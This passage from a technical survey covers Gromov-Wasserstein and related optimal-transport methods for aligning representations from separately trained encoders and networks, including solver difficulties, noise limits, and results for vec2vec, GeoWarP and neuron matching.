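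When a symmetry makes two matches fit equally well, choosing between them requires information that the symmetry changes. Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, aligned handwritten digits from two datasets with different image sizes. Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) alignment often matched 6s to 2s, probably because one looks roughly like the mirror image of the other. Their method matches pixels as well as images, and penalizes matching images whose matched pixels differ. It made fewer of these errors than GW.

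*Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in matching parts of objects between photographs by adding a term based on pairs of symmetric points on the object. But extra information does not always help. Xu and Kanan point out that, on evenly spaced inputs, a cost based on features that rotate with the inputs has the same symmetries as the distances, so it does not break the tie.

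A few known pairs can be enough to identify the correct match. Syrota and colleagues show that if the data manifold has d dimensions, d + 1 pairs uniquely determine a distance-preserving map, provided the points are close together and in general position (for example, three points on a surface must not lie on one line). In principle, one pair can break a tie between two matches, as with the faces, as long as the symmetry moves the item in that pair.

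### A constructed example with true and false statements

Suppose a language model represents one true and one false statement about each of three topics. The first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 0, 1 or 3 depending on the topic. A second model has exactly the same geometry, but the researcher does not know which of its points represents which statement.

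Exactly two one-to-one matches have zero transport cost. One is correct, and the other swaps the true and false statements within each topic. The swapped match preserves every distance, both clusters and all the topics, so a researcher who checked whether some of the paired statements shared a topic would find no errors. But if the researcher used this match to transfer "true" and "false" labels from the first model to the second, every label would be wrong.

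A small asymmetry might not prevent this. Suppose the false statement at (−1, 3) moves to (−1.2, 3) in both models. The correct match still has a transport cost of zero, and the swapped match has a cost of about 0.004. If the second model's distances also contain independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the swapped match has the lower cost about one time in ten, or about one time in four if the standard deviation is 0.2.

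Clusters of different sizes would break the symmetry if the difference were the same in both models. But if the researcher had collected mostly true statements for one model and mostly false ones for the other, matching the clusters by size would favour the swap. Identifying a single statement in both models would decide between the two original matches. Adding more unlabelled statements would not help if each true statement still had a false one in the mirror-image position.

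## Finding the match from finite and noisy samples

If the data have no symmetry and two models agree on all distances, the correct match is the only one with the lowest GW cost. But a researcher has to find it among a huge number of possible plans, usually with a limited sample of each model's representations and some error in the distances. A solver can therefore return a wrong match even when the correct one is best in theory.

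### Why GW problems are hard to solve

In ordinary transport, the cost of matching each pair of points is fixed, so any small step towards a better plan lowers the total cost, and a solver that keeps lowering it reaches the minimum. GW transport lacks this property because its cost multiplies the entries of the plan by one another.

Suppose each view has two equally weighted points at distance 1. A single number s, the weight that the first point sends to its counterpart, then determines the plan. The GW cost is 8s(1/2 − s), which is zero for the two one-to-one matches, at s = 0 and s = 1/2, and rises to 1/2 halfway between them. Kravtsova (2024), in *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, proves that the GW cost is non-convex in the plan's entries for any two finite spaces with at least two points each.

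Such humps can trap a solver. In the earlier example with points at 0, 1 and 3 in one view and 0, 2 and 3 in the other, matching them in order has a cost of 4/9 and matching them in reverse has a cost of zero. Gradually shifting weight from the first match to the second raises the cost from 4/9 to about 2.2 before it falls to zero. Shifting a little weight towards any of the other four one-to-one matches also raises the cost. The in-order match is therefore a local minimum, meaning that no small change improves it although a better plan exists.

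If we allow only one-to-one matches, the GW problem becomes a case of the quadratic assignment problem. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann introduced this problem to place factories so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. Kravtsova shows that the two objectives are the same, apart from constants, if the traffic between two factories is set to minus the distance between two points.

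Quadratic assignment is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of points. Many papers have said that GW is NP-hard too, but its link to quadratic assignment alone does not prove this, because a GW plan can also split a point's weight among several others. Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen (2026), in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein*, give what they believe is the first correct proof that GW is NP-hard, even for two simple graphs with the same number of equally weighted nodes.

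Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gives a shorter proof of NP-hardness for the squared cost. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a closed route that visits every node exactly once. Soh builds one space from a ring, with neighbours closer together than other points, and a second space from the graph, with linked nodes closer together. The minimum GW cost reaches a known threshold exactly when the ring fits onto the graph's links, so computing that minimum would also solve the route problem.

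These results concern the worst case, and a particular pair of models may be much easier to match. Breitung and colleagues leave open whether finding an approximately optimal plan is also hard. Soh points to semidefinite relaxations, which replace the GW problem with a larger convex one. These relaxations often find the global minimum and can certify it, but they take far more computation than local methods.

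In a few cases no search is necessary. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the minimum when both views are Gaussian clouds, at least one has its mean at the origin, and dot products replace distances. The best match is not unique, however, because flipping an axis of a centred Gaussian cloud leaves the cloud unchanged.

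### Entropic GW

The usual solver, entropic GW, reduces the problem to a series of ordinary transport problems. Peyré, Cuturi and Justin Solomon introduced it in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Start with a plan P, usually the evenly spread one.
2. Compute a table of costs, Cᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ (dᵢₖ − d′ⱼₗ)² Pₖₗ. The entry Cᵢⱼ is large if the distances from i disagree with the distances from j, given where P currently sends all the other points.
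3. Treat C as a fixed cost table and solve the entropic transport problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm.
4. Replace P with the result, and repeat from step 2 until the plan stops changing.

If the plan starts evenly spread, the first pass compares points only by their average distance to all points in their own set, including themselves. For points at 0, 1 and 3 these averages are 4/3, 1 and 5/3, and for points at 0, 2 and 3 they are 5/3, 1 and 4/3. If ε is small, the first pass pairs points with equal averages and so finds the reverse match, which has zero cost.

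The same start fails for points at 0, 1 and 2 matched to an identical copy. The two end points have the same average distance to the other points, so the first plan splits the weight of each end point evenly between both ends of the copy. Every later cost table has the same tie. The algorithm therefore converges to a blend of two matches, with a GW cost of about 8/9, even though each match alone has zero cost. A random start would break the tie.

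Entropic GW can also fail to converge. Houry and colleagues explain that each iteration is a gradient step of size 1/ε. Convergence requires small steps, but a plan close to the true GW optimum requires a small ε and hence large steps. The algorithm may then jump back and forth between plans.

They show that this cannot happen for a broad class of distances, which includes Euclidean distances and their squares, distances on a sphere and distances along a tree. For each distance in this class, one can place the points in a space where its values become squared Euclidean distances. Let Xᵢ and Yⱼ be the positions of the points of the two views after centring. The GW problem then reduces to finding a linear map Γ from the second space to the first, and the solver alternates between two steps:

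- Given Γ, it solves an ordinary entropic transport problem between the points (Xᵢ, ½|Xᵢ|²) and (ΓYⱼ, ½|Yⱼ|²), with squared distance as the cost.
- Given the plan P, it sets Γ = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Xᵢ Yⱼᵀ.

If each space has 20 coordinates, Γ has 400 entries, whereas a plan between two sets of 177,000 points has about 31 billion. The new solver never stores the plan. On shapes with 10,000 points, entropic GW took 426 seconds and the fastest version of the new solver took 5 seconds. Entropic GW ran out of memory at 25,000 points on Houry and colleagues' laptop. The new solver matched two shapes of 177,000 points in about six minutes. The 20 coordinates kept 80 to 90% of the variance, so the solver worked with approximate distances.

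No step raises the entropic GW cost, and the changes in Γ shrink to zero. The limit may still be only a local minimum. Houry and colleagues ran the method from 500 random starts to match a 3D figure with raised arms to one that was running. They found 25 different local minima, which swapped parts of the body. The correct match had the lowest cost and was reached from more starts than any other.

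If a researcher has known pairs and the solver's plan has a higher transport cost than the true match, the solver stopped too early, and running it from more starting points may help.

### Comparing lists of distances

Mémoli proposed a way to avoid local minima altogether. For each point, sort its distances to all the points in its own view, including the zero distance to itself. With n equally weighted points in each view, the cost of matching i to j is then the average squared difference between their sorted lists:

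Lᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σᵣ (r-th distance from i − r-th distance from j)².

The values Lᵢⱼ do not depend on where the other points go, so finding the best plan is an ordinary transport problem, which is a linear program. Its minimum is never higher than the minimum GW cost, because Lᵢⱼ uses the lowest-cost pairing of the entries, whereas the GW cost compares distances using the plan's pairing. This minimum is known as Mémoli's third lower bound.

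For points at 0, 1 and 3, the sorted distance lists are (0, 1, 3), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 3). For points at 0, 2 and 3, they are (0, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Each list occurs once in each view, so only the match that reverses the order of the points has zero cost. Any exact linear programming solver will find it.

For points at 0, 1 and 2, both end points have the same list of distances, (0, 1, 2). The linear program and GW can both swap the end points with an objective value of 0. Splitting each end point's weight equally between the two ends also gives 0 in the linear program, but gives 8/9 in GW.

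Points can have the same list of distances even in a space without symmetry. The Frucht graph has 12 nodes with three links each, and its only symmetry is the identity. Let the distance between two nodes be 1 if they are linked and 2 otherwise. Every node then has the same list of one 0, three 1s and eight 2s. If we match the graph to a copy of itself, every valid plan has zero cost in the linear program, including the one that pairs nodes at random, but only the correct match has zero GW cost.

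Syrota and colleagues prove that the true match is the unique optimum of the linear program if almost every data point has its own distribution of distances. This condition is stricter than having no symmetry, because a symmetry gives a point and its image the same distribution.

### From the linear program to GW in four stages

NGMA, the alignment method of Syrota and colleagues, uses the linear program to choose a starting point for GW. It minimises

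(1 − β) × GW cost + β × list cost

in four stages, with β = 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The first stage is the linear program and the last is GW, each with an entropy term. Each stage starts from the previous plan and uses a smaller entropy weight.

With full distributions and no entropy term, both costs are zero for the true match, so it remains an optimum as β falls, and if the data have no symmetry, it is the only optimum at every β below 1. But the problem is not convex for any β below 1, and Syrota and colleagues do not prove that the solver stays at the correct match.

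The first stage helped in their experiments. On the sphere with three unequal bumps, where GW alone often failed, the staged solver ended within 90° of the true rotation in all ten runs at every sample size from 8 landmarks (the points used for matching) upwards. The linear program alone had a smaller median error than the staged solver between 32 and 256 landmarks, so finishing with GW did not always improve the result. On the photographs of faces, the staged solver succeeded in every run that GW alone got right, and in three more.

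A user would want to know in advance whether the lists differ enough. Syrota and colleagues describe each point x by a curve Φ(x, r), the share of the data within distance r of x. Any two points have a largest vertical gap between their curves, and the margin at separation t is the smallest such gap among all pairs at least t apart. A positive margin means that no two points at least t apart have the same curve.

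Some of the gap between two curves estimated from a sample may be due to chance. The margin test uses a standard inequality for how far an estimated curve can lie from the true one. By this inequality, with 3,000 sampled points and one pair chosen in advance, a gap above about 0.054 is enough to conclude at the 5% level that the true curves differ.

The test covers only the pairs the user checks. In a low-dimensional space, a user can check pairs throughout the data, but in a high-dimensional space most pairs remain unchecked. A small gap is also weak evidence against a method. In one sphere experiment with equal-sized bumps, some distant points shared a curve and the margin was zero, but the linear program still recovered the rotation to within 5°.

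### Convex Distance Operator Transport

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Distance Operator Transport*, change the objective itself so that it has no local minima other than global ones. Their method, CDOT, compares averages of distances. For each point x in one view and y in the other, it takes the average distance from x to the partners of y, and the average distance from y to the partners of x, and penalises the squared difference. If both views have the same number of equally weighted points, the cost is the sum of the squared entries of

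DP − PD′,

where D and D′ are the two distance tables. This is convex because P enters the expression linearly before the squaring.

Chung and colleagues prove that

GW cost = CDOT cost + dispersion.

Dispersion measures how widely the distances to a point's partners vary. It is zero for a one-to-one match, so the CDOT and GW costs agree. For a blend of matches, GW penalizes dispersion and CDOT does not. On points at 0, 1 and 2, the half-and-half blend of the identity and the reversal has a CDOT cost of zero and a GW cost of 8/9, all of it from dispersion.

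A CDOT cost of zero therefore does not mean that two spaces are isomorphic. Chung and colleagues give the example of a ring of 8 nodes and a ring of 12. If we divide the distances in each ring by the largest one, the average distance from any node is 1/2 in both, so even a plan that pairs the nodes at random has zero cost. CDOT is guaranteed to find a minimum, but the minimum may give no information about which points correspond.

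The researchers tested CDOT on structural brain networks from the OASIS-3 dataset, which has 696 people and 170 regions per network. They matched all 4,950 pairs of networks from the first 100 people. The correct match is known because all the networks use the same atlas. CDOT and fused GW also received a label for each region, which placed it in one of six groups by position (left, right or central) and type (cortical or subcortical). The researchers turned each plan into a one-to-one match and counted the regions matched to themselves.

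| Method | Diffusion distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| CDOT | 61% | 46% |
| Fused GW | 19% | 54% |
| Entropic fused GW | 41% | 46% |

Guessing within the six groups would match about 6 of the 170 regions correctly, or 3.5%, so all these scores show that the distances carry information. CDOT scores far higher than fused GW with diffusion distance, but fused GW does better with shortest-path distance, even though its solver may have stopped at a local minimum. When each method uses its better distance, CDOT leads by about eight percentage points. The test matched structure with structure across people, so it does not show how well CDOT would match structure with function.

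Chung and colleagues also bound how far the cost of the computed plan can be from the minimum for the full distributions. The bound has one term that shrinks as the solver runs longer and another that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n samples in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Halving the second term in 16 dimensions takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as many points. The bound applies only to the cost, so it does not limit how many points have the wrong partner.

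### The same items or independent samples

How well a match can be recovered also depends on whether the two samples contain the same items. Suppose two models encode the same 3,000 images and someone shuffles one set of representations. If every pair of images is the same distance apart in both models, the two distance tables differ only in the order of their rows and columns.

When at least three images are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, with probability one no two pairs of images are the same distance apart, so only one reordering makes the distance tables equal. Syrota and colleagues prove that the correct order is then the unique optimum for GW, the linear program, and every mixture of the two. The linear program recovered the rotation exactly from as few as three shared points, even on the uniform sphere, where independent samples cannot determine the rotation.

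NP-hardness is not an obstacle in this case because an exact linear program finds the order. But the result requires the models to agree on distances. When NGMA aligned models that had encoded the same images, it ranked the true partner first for at least 99% of test images in every MNIST and FashionMNIST setting. For models with different priors, replacing the pullback distances with Euclidean ones in a GW plan lowered that share to 35% on MNIST and 68% on FashionMNIST.

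If the samples are independent, such as unrelated collections of photographs and texts, no point in one has an exact partner in the other. A plan can at best match each point to something close to its true counterpart. Syrota and colleagues prove that if the data have no symmetry, the optimal plans converge to the true match as both samples grow. For the linear program alone, convergence also requires almost every point to have a unique distribution of distances.

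This guarantee gives no convergence rate, so a researcher cannot use it to decide whether 3,000 or 3 million points are enough. It also covers only global optima, while practical GW solvers may return local ones.

A method that recovers the hidden pairing of known items may still fail on independent samples, which are harder to match. A researcher who plans to use the method on independent samples should also test it on two samples with no items in common.

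### How much noise a match can survive

Two real models rarely agree exactly on distances, even for the same items. Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, study how much disagreement still allows a researcher to recover the match. In their model, the first view has n points x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, and every coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. Each point of the second view is

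yᵢ = Q x_π(i) + σzᵢ,

where Q is an unknown rotation or reflection, π is the unknown order, and zᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The task of finding both Q and π is the Procrustes–Wasserstein problem. Even and colleagues show that it is essentially equivalent to matching the two tables of dot products, which is the kernel form of GW restricted to one-to-one matches.

Their first theorem applies if d ≥ 2 log n, which for 5,000 points means at least 18 dimensions. It concerns the order and rotation that fit the data best. For large n, with high probability, the share of points with the wrong partner is at most the largest of

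60σ²,  c₁d/n  and  c₂ log n / (d log d),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that the theorem does not specify. All three must be small for the guarantee to be useful. At σ = 0.1 the first is already 0.6, so the theorem guarantees at most 40% correct matches, though the actual result may be better. At σ = 0.02 it falls to 0.024. Hidden states with thousands of coordinates easily meet the condition on d, but then the second term is a problem. For 5,000 nouns and 4,096 coordinates, d/n is 0.82.

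In low dimensions, the answer depends on how success is defined. The table combines results from Even and colleagues with earlier ones they summarise, and omits constants.

| Dimensions | Goal | σ must be much smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| d far below log n | every partner is correct | n^(−2/d) |
| d far below log n | nearly every partner is correct | n^(−1/d) |
| d far below log n | partners are close to the correct ones on average | d^(−1/2) |
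| d far above log n | nearly every partner is correct | 1 |

For 10,000 points in a plane, the first three limits are 0.0001, 0.01 and about 0.7. Nearest neighbours are about 0.01 apart, so even slight noise makes them indistinguishable. Swapping neighbours moves each partner only a little, so a plan can recover the rotation and the broad arrangement of the points while getting most individual partners wrong. Such a plan may be good enough for comparing clusters, but not for finding the counterpart of a particular item.

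These theorems describe what is possible with unlimited computation. The running time of the estimators behind them can grow faster than any polynomial. The Ping-Pong algorithm, a practical method that Even and colleagues also propose, first solves a convex version of the matching problem, then alternates between finding the best rotation for the current match and the best match for the current rotation.

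The guarantee for this algorithm is much weaker. It covers a single step and applies only at noise levels far below those at which the theory shows a match can be recovered. To keep the share of wrong partners below δ, it requires σ ≤ n^(−13/δ), which is 10⁻⁵² for 100 points and δ = 1/2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations with noise as high as σ = 0.34, the algorithm mostly did better than an earlier method of the same kind.

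The model also assumes that both views contain the same items and differ only by a rotation or reflection and independent noise. A researcher with some known pairs can check the second assumption by fitting the best rotation to those pairs and examining the residuals. The FashionMNIST models with different priors would fail this check because they differ mainly by stretching and bending, which the noise thresholds do not cover.

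## Evidence from independently trained encoders

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. If two groups train encoders separately, a researcher can run both on the same inputs and test an alignment of their outputs against the known pairing. The GW theorems require distances in the two representations to match, and these tests show how closely they do in real models.

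### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that separately trained encoders become more alike as they grow, even if one learns from text and the other from images. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and found more overlap for stronger language models.

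*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can produce some of this apparent convergence. In a finite sample, two unrelated representations have a CKA above zero. It grows roughly in proportion to d/n for d coordinates and n inputs, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing many times and record the best score each time. They then count only the amount by which the real score exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

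Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They conclude that the models' representations become similar in which points are neighbours, but not in how far apart the points are. This is a problem for GW because it aligns representations by comparing the distances within each one.

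Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, and in a collection that small, an image's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million and still counted ten neighbours, the overlap between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two models of the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between images and text held steady only when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection.

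Part of this dispute is about what counts as agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in scale and in whether they use distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange criteria for agreement in a lattice. They argue that the hypothesis is a claim about agreement at the top of the lattice, while neighbour overlap is near the bottom.

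### From word vectors to sentence vectors

The first attempts to align encoders without pairs used word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that words in different languages form similar arrangements, and fitted a linear map between two languages from a small dictionary. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used GW transport to match words without a dictionary. Words suit this approach because most have a counterpart in the other language, whereas two collections of sentences may have no sentence in common.

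Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed this harder case in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with a method called vec2vec. They were partly concerned about security, because someone who stole a database of sentence vectors could translate the vectors into a known encoder's space and learn what the texts were about.

Vec2vec trains networks to translate each encoder's vectors into the other's space. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the right distribution. To help match each translated vector to the other encoder's vector for the same sentence, vec2vec penalises translations that change the dot products between sentence vectors, or that fail to return a vector to its starting point when it is translated there and back. In one test, removing either penalty cut the share of correctly matched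 sentences from 91% to about zero.

vec2vec, trained on a million texts per encoder, ranked the true partner first among 8,192 candidates for 82 to 100% of sentences, depending on the encoders. GW transport failed whenever the two encoders were built on different base models, placing the true partner at an average rank of about 2,700 to 3,900, compared with about 4,096 by chance. It failed even though every sentence's true partner was among the candidates, which should have made the task easier.

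The vectors did contain enough information for a match. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) aligned the same encoders with a nearly orthogonal map, and the true partner ranked first for 96 to 100% of sentences. The method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. The average cosine similarity between a mapped sentence and its true partner was only about 0.5 to 0.7, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions that was usually enough to rank the partner above 8,191 other candidates.

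Dar's method first groups the sentences into about 20 clusters per encoder and matches the clusters, which is a much smaller search than matching thousands of sentences. The method often failed on one pair of encoders until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. A user without true pairs to test against might not have noticed these failures.

### How GeoWarP works

Schnaus and colleagues developed GeoWarP from this idea to align encoders of different kinds of data, such as photographs and captions. Photographs and captions have no common data space for a pullback metric, so GeoWarP relies on ordinary dot products. It subtracts the mean from each view, scales every vector to length one, and then takes four steps:

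1. **Clustering.** It draws 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions at random and divides each sample into 30 clusters. The average of a cluster's members is its centre.
2. **Matching the centres.** It looks for the one-to-one match between the two sets of centres with the highest CKA, which is a form of the GW problem. There are about 2.7 × 10³² possible matches, but on a similar benchmark the solver found provably optimal matches for up to 40 items. GeoWarP repeats these two steps 30 times with new samples and averages the results.
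3. **Fitting an orthogonal map.** A photograph and a caption get a high score if the photograph is similar to image centres whose partners are similar to the caption. GeoWarP uses these scores to pair photographs with captions, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings each photograph closest to its provisional partner.
4. **Refinement.** For 100 rounds, it draws new samples, applies the current map to the photographs, matches them to captions by ordinary transport, and fits the map again.

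In the experiments, the training data did not include any photograph's own caption, so no provisional pair was an exact match. A photograph of a dog might get a caption about a different dog. The map can still be roughly right if these errors average out over thousands of pairs.

Schnaus and colleagues measure the error on held-out pairs. For each photograph, they compute the share of other captions that lie closer to its mapped position than its own caption does. These shares average 0 for a perfect alignment and about 0.5 for a random one.

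By this measure, the first two steps make the problem solvable. For two text encoders, GTR and GTE, a GW solver working on 1,024 individual sentences had an error of 0.46 from a random start and 0.53 from an evenly spread plan. Matching cluster centres gave an error of 0.000 before any refinement. Both methods used the same encoders, so ordinary GW failed because of the search.

### Results across encoders and domains

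| Two views | GeoWarP error | Error of other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in two text encoders | 0.000 | mini-vec2vec 0.0003, vec2vec 0.409 |
| Brain responses of two people | 0.033 | Platonic Brain 0.035 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.089 | SCOT+ 0.121 |
| Photographs and captions from one dataset | 0.154 | mini-vec2vec 0.223 |
| Photographs and captions from different datasets | 0.236 | |

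Vec2vec does much worse here than in the tests by Jha and colleagues, who reported the best of several training runs. Schnaus and colleagues averaged over all runs and used a quarter as many texts. The average is a better guide to what a user without pairs can expect, because that user cannot tell which run worked best.

The image results are averages over 21 combinations of vision and language models, tested on 40,504 captioned photographs from MS COCO. An error of 0.154 means that about 6,200 other captions lie closer to a typical photograph than its own. A CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs has an error of 0.0006, or about 24 captions. GeoWarp therefore rarely identifies the right caption, but it transfers broad categories. When the researchers mapped images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, into the language space and chose the nearest class name, they were right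 47% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

Results also varied widely around the averages. For DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the error was only 0.020. When the photographs and captions came from different datasets, most model pairs did about as well as before. The average error rose to 0.236 mainly because one way of extracting vectors from Qwen3-8B failed on the second dataset's longer captions.

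To find out when alignment works, Schnaus and colleagues compared 14 pairs of views from seven fields, including astronomy, chemistry and medicine. CKA, computed on true pairs, explained 69% of the variance in GeoWarP's error. All six pairs of views with a CKA of 0.25 or less, including galaxy images with galaxy spectra and tissue slides with CT scans, had errors near chance.

This relationship is partly built in, because GeoWarP chooses its cluster matches by maximising CKA. A high CKA is also no guarantee of success:

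| Two views | CKA on true pairs | GeoWarP error |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in two text encoders | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gene activity and surface proteins in cells | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gene activity and DNA accessibility in four cell lines | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The first two rows have nearly the same CKA but very different errors. In the third, the error varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.13). Schnaus and colleagues examined a typical run on the four cell lines. GeoWarP had separated all four but swapped two, so half of the labels were wrong. A biologist who saw four clean clusters in each view would have had no reason to suspect the mistake.

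CKA also requires true pairs, so a researcher who has none cannot use it to check whether two spaces are similar enough to align. Schnaus and colleagues say they cannot yet reliably determine this from unpaired data alone.

### Coarse categories and fine neighbourhoods

Schnaus and colleagues also tested whether images and text agree more about broad categories than about details. They divided photographs and captions into joint clusters, then measured agreement among the cluster centres and among points within a single cluster, using the same number of points each time. Agreement was much higher among the centres. By most measures, the ten strongest directions of variation in each view accounted for most of the total agreement.

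Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. The RSA score between image and text models was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions and 0.55 with all of them. The weaker directions match between two vision models or between two language models, so they are not just noise. Image models seem to share one consistent fine structure and text models another. More detailed captions improved the agreement between image and text models only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

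The GW cost gives little weight to this disagreement. If a view consists of 30 clusters of equal size, only about 3% of all pairs of points lie within one cluster. A plan that matches the clusters correctly but scrambles the points within them can therefore have a low cost. GeoWarP's alignment may be good enough to find which region of a text space corresponds to photographs of animals, but not to find the counterpart of a particular photograph.

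Translating between two text encoders can also lose fine detail when the texts are unlike the training data. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages, then applied it to medical records. For one pair of encoders, Granite and GTE, the share of texts whose true partner ranked first fell from 95% to 8%. The true partner's average rank was 346 out of 8,192, still far better than chance. The translated vectors landed in roughly the right region, among many similar records.

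Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that encoders share structure but argue that this structure need not reflect a fundamental level of reality, because people produced all the data and designed all the training methods. For alignment, the practical risk is that agreement on everyday categories may not extend to subjects that are rare in one model's training data. An error score averaged over everyday photographs would not detect this problem.

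### What a few known pairs add

A few known pairs can help resolve matches that unlabelled geometry leaves ambiguous. Ramidi and Scharp describe Aho and colleagues' simulation of early word learning, in which a program matched two new words to two new images by choosing the pairing that best fitted the similarities to words it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known words and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

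GeoWarP can use known pairs in a similar way. When it matches cluster centres, it also compares how similar each centre is to the known photographs or captions. This comparison plays the role of the direct cost in fused GW. GeoWarP then includes the known pairs whenever it fits the orthogonal map, and gives them the same total weight as the provisional pairs.

*SOTAlign* (Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same situation, in which a researcher has a few pairs and a large amount of unpaired data. It also uses optimal transport to align vision and language encoders. Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with SOTAlign and six other methods on MS COCO, giving each the same 1 to 1,000 known pairs. GeoWarP had the lowest error throughout:

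- With up to 20 pairs, its error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competitor.
- With 100 pairs, it was 3.2 times lower.
- With 1,000 pairs, an orthogonal map fitted to the pairs alone did almost as well.

GeoWarP's map correctly classified 79.6% of CIFAR-10 images without any pairs, and SOTAlign did not reach that accuracy even with 1,000 pairs. However, the comparison used only DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, which GeoWarP aligns unusually well without pairs, so its lead may be smaller for other encoders.

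Unpaired data help most when pairs are scarce. Twenty pairs determine how to map at most 20 independent directions, but an encoder may have several hundred, so the mapping for the rest has to come from the unpaired data.

Schnaus and colleagues also used the alignment to generate images from captions. They trained an image generator without any text, mapped MS COCO captions into its input space, and had another model answer questions about the resulting images. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the caption for each of two text encoders.

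| Known pairs | GeoWarP, MPNet | GeoWarP, Contriever | Linear map, MPNet | Linear map, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Most of GeoWarP's improvement came from the first ten pairs. They helped Contriever more than MPNet, which started out better aligned and had MS COCO captions in its training data. With 100 pairs, GeoWarP still scored considerably below a system trained on tens of millions of image-text pairs, which reached 0.85.

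Language models in the same family often share a vocabulary, so the vector for "dog" in one model is already paired with the vector for "dog" in another. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared the similarities among 20,000 shared tokens and found high correlations between most models of the same family. Some Llama 3 models have separate input and output vectors for each token, and only the output vectors agreed well with those of other models. Because the tokens were already paired, Lee and colleagues could fit a linear map to them without optimal transport.

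A researcher with very few pairs may do better to keep some for testing. Suppose 20 held-out photographs have known captions, and the researcher ranks each caption among thousands of others. If the alignment were random and the ranks independent, the average error would fall between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of cases, so a result of 0.15 would be strong evidence of a real alignment. The test pairs should cover every category that matters. In the example with four cell lines, test pairs from only the two correctly matched lines would not have revealed the swap.

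## Matching neurons, features and layers through activations or weights

Researchers seldom have known pairs of matching neurons for fitting or testing an alignment. They can compensate by running both networks on the same inputs, representing each neuron by its list of responses, and using the distance between two lists as the ground metric. Matching the neurons is then an ordinary transport problem. An exact solver finds the minimum in roughly cubic time in the number of neurons, without the local minima that trap Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) solvers.

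Matching neurons by their activations requires comparing responses to the same parts of the input, but two language models may split a sentence into different tokens, and two vision models may divide an image into different grids. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) handles text by averaging each neuron's activations over the tokens that overlap a given stretch, and images by interpolating the activations onto a common grid.

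### The soft-matching distance

Khosla and Williams call their transport distance between two sets of neurons the soft-matching distance. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the response lists of neurons in networks with N and N′ neurons, it is

d = √(minimum over valid plans P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|²),

where the row totals are 1/N and the column totals 1/N′. If the second network contains two exact copies of every neuron in the first, the plan splits each neuron's weight between the copies and the distance is zero.

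Unlike RSA and CKA, the soft-matching distance is sensitive to rotation. Suppose a network has two neurons, whose responses to two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating its activations by 45° gives neurons with responses (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The two inputs are still √2 apart, so the networks are identical under RSA and CKA. The soft-matching distance between them is 0.77, because no neuron in one network has the same responses as a neuron in the other.

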